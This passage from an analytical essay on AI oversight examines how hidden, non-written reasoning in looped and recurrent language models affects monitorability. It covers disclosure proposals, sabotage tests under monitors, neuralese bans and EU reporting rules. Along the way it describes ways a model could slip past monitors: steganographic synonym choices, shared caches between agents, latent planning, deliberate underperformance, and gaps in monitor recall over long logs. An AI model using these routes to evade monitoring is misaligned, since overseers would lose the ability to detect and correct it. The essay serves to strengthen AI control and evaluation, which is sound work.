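- The largest number of loops that Astra used in training, and what happens to its horizon when it runs with more or fewer.

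An experiment would give better evidence about the cause than any of these. OpenAI could train two smaller models on the same data, one looped and one not, until they predict text equally well, and then compare their horizons. If the looped model's horizon is longer, looping adds something that perplexity doesn't capture. OpenAI could also give both models the same reinforcement learning to see whether controllability rises only in the looped one.

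The graph of perplexity against horizon that draganover wants every developer to publish would be an easier check. If Astra falls on the same line as OpenAI's earlier models, better pretraining is enough to explain its horizon. If it falls well above the line, something else contributed, and looping would be the first thing to examine.

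## What evaluators are asked to do differently

When critics asked about Astra's architecture, OpenAI answered with a ratio that nobody outside the company could check. A week after the model's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommended that developers instead publish regular, independently checked figures on how much their models could compute or communicate without readable text.

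### What companies would disclose

The main figure would be opaque serial depth, the longest chain of steps between one readable token and the next. A developer would report this depth for its deepest model in regular use and for the models its staff use most. It would publish its method and also apply it to open-weight models, so that it could give its own figures as multiples of a public one.

Suppose a developer reports 4.6 times the depth of Gemma 3 1B. By Redwood Research's formula, this fits both an ordinary transformer with 100 layers and a transformer with 50 layers that run twice. Outsiders couldn't tell which, but the difference hardly matters for oversight.

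The figures would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best model publicly available six months earlier, including prototypes the company never releases. Redwood Research wants to include prototypes because a company can abandon a design more easily at that stage, and because outside researchers who study monitoring need to keep up with new designs.

Outside evaluators would check the figures by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture. Employees would also have a way to report false claims to the evaluators. This is weaker than reading the code, because the evaluators would have to find staff who know how the parts fit together. An engineer may know the number of loops but not which loops share a cache. Still, a company could hide a false figure only if every employee who knew it was false kept quiet.

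Measuring depth alone can miss hidden communication between agents, because an agent that passes part of its key-value cache to another can move a lot of information while adding only a little depth. Under the proposal, evaluators therefore also check whether agents exchange vectors, share caches or keep common memories in a form that people can't read. For large groups of agents, Redwood Research suggests also measuring the total computation that the agents perform while connected only by unreadable messages.

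Companies would also share their evidence on how architecture and training affect monitorability, and give outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets. These reviews would happen about every six months, and possibly also whenever a new method produced a near-frontier model with much greater depth.

Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what test results would convince it that such an architecture doesn't harm monitoring, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

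### A figure available before training

A company that tests a finished model has already paid for the training run and has strong reasons to use the result. Sheffield and colleagues want a measure that a developer can work out from the architecture, the training recipe and the intended settings, and use to help decide which model to train.

The drawback of a depth figure is that most of what happens in later training doesn't change it. For example, no depth figure would have shown the rise in Astra's control over its reasoning.

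Redwood Research deliberately accepts that the measure doesn't require legible reasoning. If it did, companies would have an incentive to train their models to write clean English, which could make the reasoning look better while overseers learned less from it. Companies also couldn't know in advance whether a model would pass. The researchers also suspect that garbled reasoning will be easier to fix in models that still have to reason in text. These arguments are convincing as long as depth serves as an early warning, but they don't help if a company presents a low depth figure as proof that monitors can understand its model.

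Companies often train one model on another's outputs. A shallow model trained on a deep model's outputs might learn skills that it couldn't have learned alone under human monitoring, such as hiding messages in ordinary text. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies disclose when they train models this way.

The figure can also be too high for harmless reasons, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's normalisation steps. In such a case, a company could justify leaving the steps out, while revealing almost nothing, by stating how little arithmetic they involve and that they contain no learned weights.

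### Trade secrets

Developers especially want to keep their architectures secret from competitors. The proposal limits what competitors would learn. A developer reports its model's depth as a multiple of Gemma's, which doesn't reveal how the layers work, and evaluators never see the design. OpenAI has already published a ratio of this kind for Astra, so developers seem able to tolerate the disclosure. But OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-4, whose depth is secret. An open-weight reference model would fix this, because its depth is public.

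Redwood Research also wants companies to say roughly how much of their research computing power and how many researchers they devote to architectures that allow more hidden reasoning. Competitors could learn from this where a company expects its next gains, which may be more useful to them than a depth figure. Redwood concedes that companies would have to share some intellectual property but argues that the public interest outweighs this. A company could limit what competitors learn by giving these details only to a regulator, but then outside researchers couldn't use them.

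### Testing behaviour instead

Depth matters only because of what models might do with it, so it seems natural to test that directly. One option is to measure what a model can do without written reasoning. Redwood Research proposes this as an addition or alternative to depth, using the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. If past models gained 8 points without reasoning for every 10 points they gained overall, and a new design gains 20 for every 10, the design probably favours hidden reasoning. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

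It is hard to get a model to show its full ability. With too little prompting or training, it may underperform, deliberately or not, but too much may teach it abilities it didn't have. This is harder still with new architectures, because nobody yet knows how much prompting or training is right for them.

Evaluators could also test whether monitors catch misbehaviour. The online post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes that companies use a model internally only if it fails at difficult sabotage under supervision. In such a test, the model has an ordinary main task, such as fixing a bug, and a secret one, such as copying a password. An equally capable monitor watches it, with the interpretability tools the company uses in practice. If the model completes the secret task unnoticed, the company would have to improve the monitor or undo the change that made the model harder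 to watch. The rule doesn't restrict architecture, so it would allow latent reasoning if monitors could still catch the sabotage.

The result depends on how hard the testers push the model to avoid the monitor. Redwood Research describes several levels, from a simple instruction, through an optimised prompt, to fine-tuning and finally heavy training. At the top level, most models may well get past the monitor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect fine-tuning to beat it eventually. An overseer therefore learns little from a simple pass or fail, and it is more useful to know how much training a model needs to get past the monitor. The post suggests matching the pressure in the test to the pressure the model's real training puts on its written reasoning.

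Testers can also reword the reasoning partway through and let the model continue. A model that hid the order of five cups in its choice of synonyms would then lose track of that order. But rewording can also lower accuracy for other reasons, for example by removing words that express doubt, so a drop doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything.

The argument for judging models by behaviour alone is that architecture matters to overseers only insofar as it helps models escape detection, which these tests measure. Replies to the post object that disputes over the results would begin after the company had a finished model that many people wanted to ship. Starting again would be very expensive, so the company would probably settle for some fine-tuning and a second test. The replies also object that the tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to include, whereas reading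 a model's reasoning can reveal others. Redwood Research's auditing games, in which auditors have to find out what is wrong with a deliberately flawed model without being told the flaw, would help a little with this.

Another reply is that a new architecture might make no difference at first but speed up later progress. For example, two designs might both start with a no-CoT horizon of three minutes, but one doubles its horizon every year and the other every six months. After six months the horizons are about four and six minutes, a difference that current tests could easily miss. After three years they are 24 minutes and more than three hours, and by then the company may be too committed to the faster design to give it up.

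The post's answer is that it's easier to get a design withdrawn once there is clear evidence of harm. That is plausible, but it helps only if the evidence arrives in time. The two approaches fit together well if a company must run the behavioural tests when depth increases, and what it may do with the model depends on the results. Much of Redwood's proposal already works this way.

### Avoiding recurrent designs

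Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures so that people can keep reading how models reason. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. The recommendation applies only "all else equal", and the Forum accepts that other considerations may override it.

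*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models' reasoning readable, but each developer fears losing to a rival that gets the same performance more cheaply without doing so. The paper calls the overall cost of keeping reasoning readable the "monitorability tax". The size of this tax determines whether voluntary agreements are enough or whether governments need domestic rules or international agreements. The paper recommends that governments prepare ways to verify compliance now, and that researchers work on monitoring the next architectures in case the effort to keep the current ones fails.

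A ban also has to define what it covers. A rule against "recurrent" models would forbid Olmo Hybrid and Kimi K3, even though their linear layers add comparatively little depth. It might also miss a transformer that looped 32 times, since nothing in it carries a state from token to token. One commenter on the post argues that a precise ban is feasible for models whose hidden chains grow without limit, but puts the chance that such models become a problem at only about 25%. Another doubts that anyone can write enforceable rules about something as vague as neuralese.

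A rule could distinguish designs by depth, because nonlinear recurrence, latent thoughts and caches shared between loops can multiply depth by hundreds or thousands. A rule against designs with these features would depend little on how people count steps. A limit of, say, 150 layers is much harder to justify, because nothing in the theory or the experiments shows that depth becomes dangerous at a particular point.

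### Matching tests to limits

Evaluators can also choose tests based on what they know about an architecture. The next table lists the main cases and separates results established by experiment or proof from those that still have to be inferred.

| Limit | Where it matters | Test | Published evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak recall | A recurrent model or hybrid monitors long logs | Plant details at varied positions | Recurrent models lose details from long inputs, and hybrids depend on a few attention heads | Such monitors will miss suspicious actions in real logs |
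| Weak state tracking | A model follows code or changing permissions without notes | Vary the number and kind of changes, with and without notes | Frontier models fall to chance on the harder kinds of change in long inputs | Real logs contain many changes of the harder kinds |
| Serial depth | A model plans without writing the plan down | Compare tasks that split into parts with tasks whose steps depend on one another | Proofs limit what one pass can compute, and tests show that models can do more of it each year | Dangerous plans need more hidden steps than models can take |

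A monitor reading a log of 100,000 tokens might see an early line showing that someone created the account backup-7 to copy one folder. Much later, backup-7 downloads a file from a different folder. Neither line is suspicious by itself, so the monitor must still have the first in memory when it reaches the second. Jelassi and colleagues found that recurrent models do well when a description of what to look for comes before the text. An instruction to report any attempt to switch off logging is such a description, but the monitor gets no advance indication that the line about backup-7 will matter.

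An evaluator should therefore vary both the position of the first line and its distance from the second, and report the results for each position separately. A monitor that catches every case at nine positions and 40% at the tenth averages 94%, which hides a gap an agent could exploit. Each position also needs enough logs. If the monitor misses one case in ten at some position, a test with ten logs will show no misses about 35% of the time, and a test with fifty less than 1% of the time.

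Good results on needle tests, which some hybrids achieve, can't replace this test. Needle tests measure whether a model can find a particular fact it is asked for, so they are weaker evidence of whether it can spot unexpected connections between distant lines. If the monitor will have a search tool when deployed, the evaluator should also run the test with one.

For state tracking, the kind of change matters more than the length of the log. Most permission changes grant or revoke access, replacing an earlier setting, and models handle these fairly well. Changes whose effect depends on the current state are harder. Suppose a company runs one live server and one standby server, and the log records only "failover" each time they trade places. After 37 failovers, the original standby server is live, because 37 is odd. Working this out is the parity problem, and with five machines trading roles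 in changing pairs, it becomes the cup problem.

An evaluator should count how often such entries occur in the logs the monitor will read before worrying about these theorems. If they are common, the simplest remedy may be to have the monitor write down the current state after every change. Testing the monitor with and without these notes shows whether that works. A low score without notes is a weakness in a monitor, but it is reassuring in an agent that might misbehave, because the agent would have to leave notes that a monitor could read.

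The argument about hidden planning is the best developed of the three. Like Korbak and colleagues, Redwood Research expects the most worrying actions to take many steps in sequence, because a model has to develop and revise a strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a related result in complexity theory. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't in general solve planning in a Markov decision process, where each action can lead to several outcomes with known probabilities.

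Neither argument measures how many steps a real plan takes. A plan to delete one log file at the right moment may need very few, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that monitoring written reasoning won't catch harms that don't require complex reasoning. Evaluators can test a model by running the comparison in the table with planning problems. They can also study real cases of misbehaviour and look for the largest piece of reasoning the model never wrote down, as Redwood Research suggests.

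### "The model can't compute this"

Evaluators may be tempted to save money by skipping tests of tasks that a theorem shows the model's architecture can't perform.

This argument works only if the proof covers the system people will use, including its written reasoning, tools and files. The proof has to apply at the input lengths the system will receive. It also has to rule out approximate solutions that are good enough to cause harm.

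Suppose a developer wants to skip part of a hacking evaluation in which an agent starts with one stolen login and has to find a route through a network of computers to a database. The developer argues that the model can't plan the attack because, if standard conjectures hold, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't decide for every network whether a path joins two points.

The proof covers a single pass without written reasoning, but the agent can write out its reasoning. It can list the computers it has reached, add every computer one connection further away, and repeat. In a network of 200 computers, the list never has more than 200 entries, so the search fits easily into a normal chain of thought. An agent with a command line can also write a short program that finds the route. The argument therefore fails for almost any agent in use today.

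Without tools or written reasoning, the agent has to find the route silently. The proof shows that it will then fail on some networks, but not how large they have to be. Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling method needs only three rounds to find routes of up to eight connections, so the number of layers needn't prevent a model from finding short routes. Only testing can show whether a trained model can find them.

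Finally, the proof concerns a model that is right about every network, but an attacker needs only one working route. The model may be able to guess one from the computers' names, for example by starting with a machine called "admin-gateway". If each guess is independent and has a 5% chance of being right, the model has a 64% chance of finding a working route at least once in 20 attempts. The argument fails for these three reasons, so the developer has to run the test.

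Memory limits give a stronger argument because they don't depend on a conjecture and they set a definite limit on length. The largest Mamba in the copying experiments has a state of about 10 megabytes, so if it reads a one-gigabyte compressed file and then loses access to it, it can't write out the whole file. But it could in principle keep about 1%, which is enough to do damage if that part contains passwords. The argument also fails if the model can save notes while it reads or run a copy command.

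When companies do argue that a model is safe because it can't do something, they rely more on tests than on theorems. According to *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, the most important argument in developers' reports on misalignment risk is that models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without auditors or monitors catching them. This argument can hold even when models use tools and written reasoning, because it claims only that they can't carry out the sabotage undetected. It also has to be retested for every new model, since models are getting better at hidden reasoning and at controlling their written reasoning. One commenter asks how the argument can still hold after recent incidents in which auditing and monitoring failed to catch models.

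### Architecture in the EU's code of practice

The EU already asks developers to report on architecture. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, though the office can allow a short delay. As Constantin points out, the monitorability reports requested in 2025 would therefore have an official recipient.

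The report has to describe the architecture in general terms and explain how the model differs from the company's others. It should also include anything that materially changes the risks. The code's examples of such changes include new architectures that greatly improve efficiency or capability, and a chain of thought that is "less legible by humans". The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security laws require them, and EU law protects commercial secrets. Redwood's proposal is broader in some respects, since it covers internal prototypes and would make the main figures public.

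Under the code, companies have to run lighter tests at certain points during development. The code suggests defining these points by measures such as time, training compute and inference compute. Architecture isn't among the examples, although a company could add it. Every new model needs a full risk assessment before release, but the code doesn't call for different tests when the architecture changes.

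Some changes of depth would probably still require an updated report. A company has to update its report if more inference compute materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. If it makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish a new assessment before releasing the changed model. Running a looped model for more loops uses more compute per token, so a developer that increased the number of loops after release could fall under this rule.

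The code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify for this exemption, the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. Bick and colleagues' results suggest that a recurrent model could score low on multiple-choice benchmarks because of its weak recall. It could then qualify despite having the dangerous knowledge those benchmarks test for. But the exemption also requires that no known difference between the models could foreseeably add to the risk. An evaluator who knows about the recall weakness therefore has grounds to ask for a test in which the model answers in its own words.
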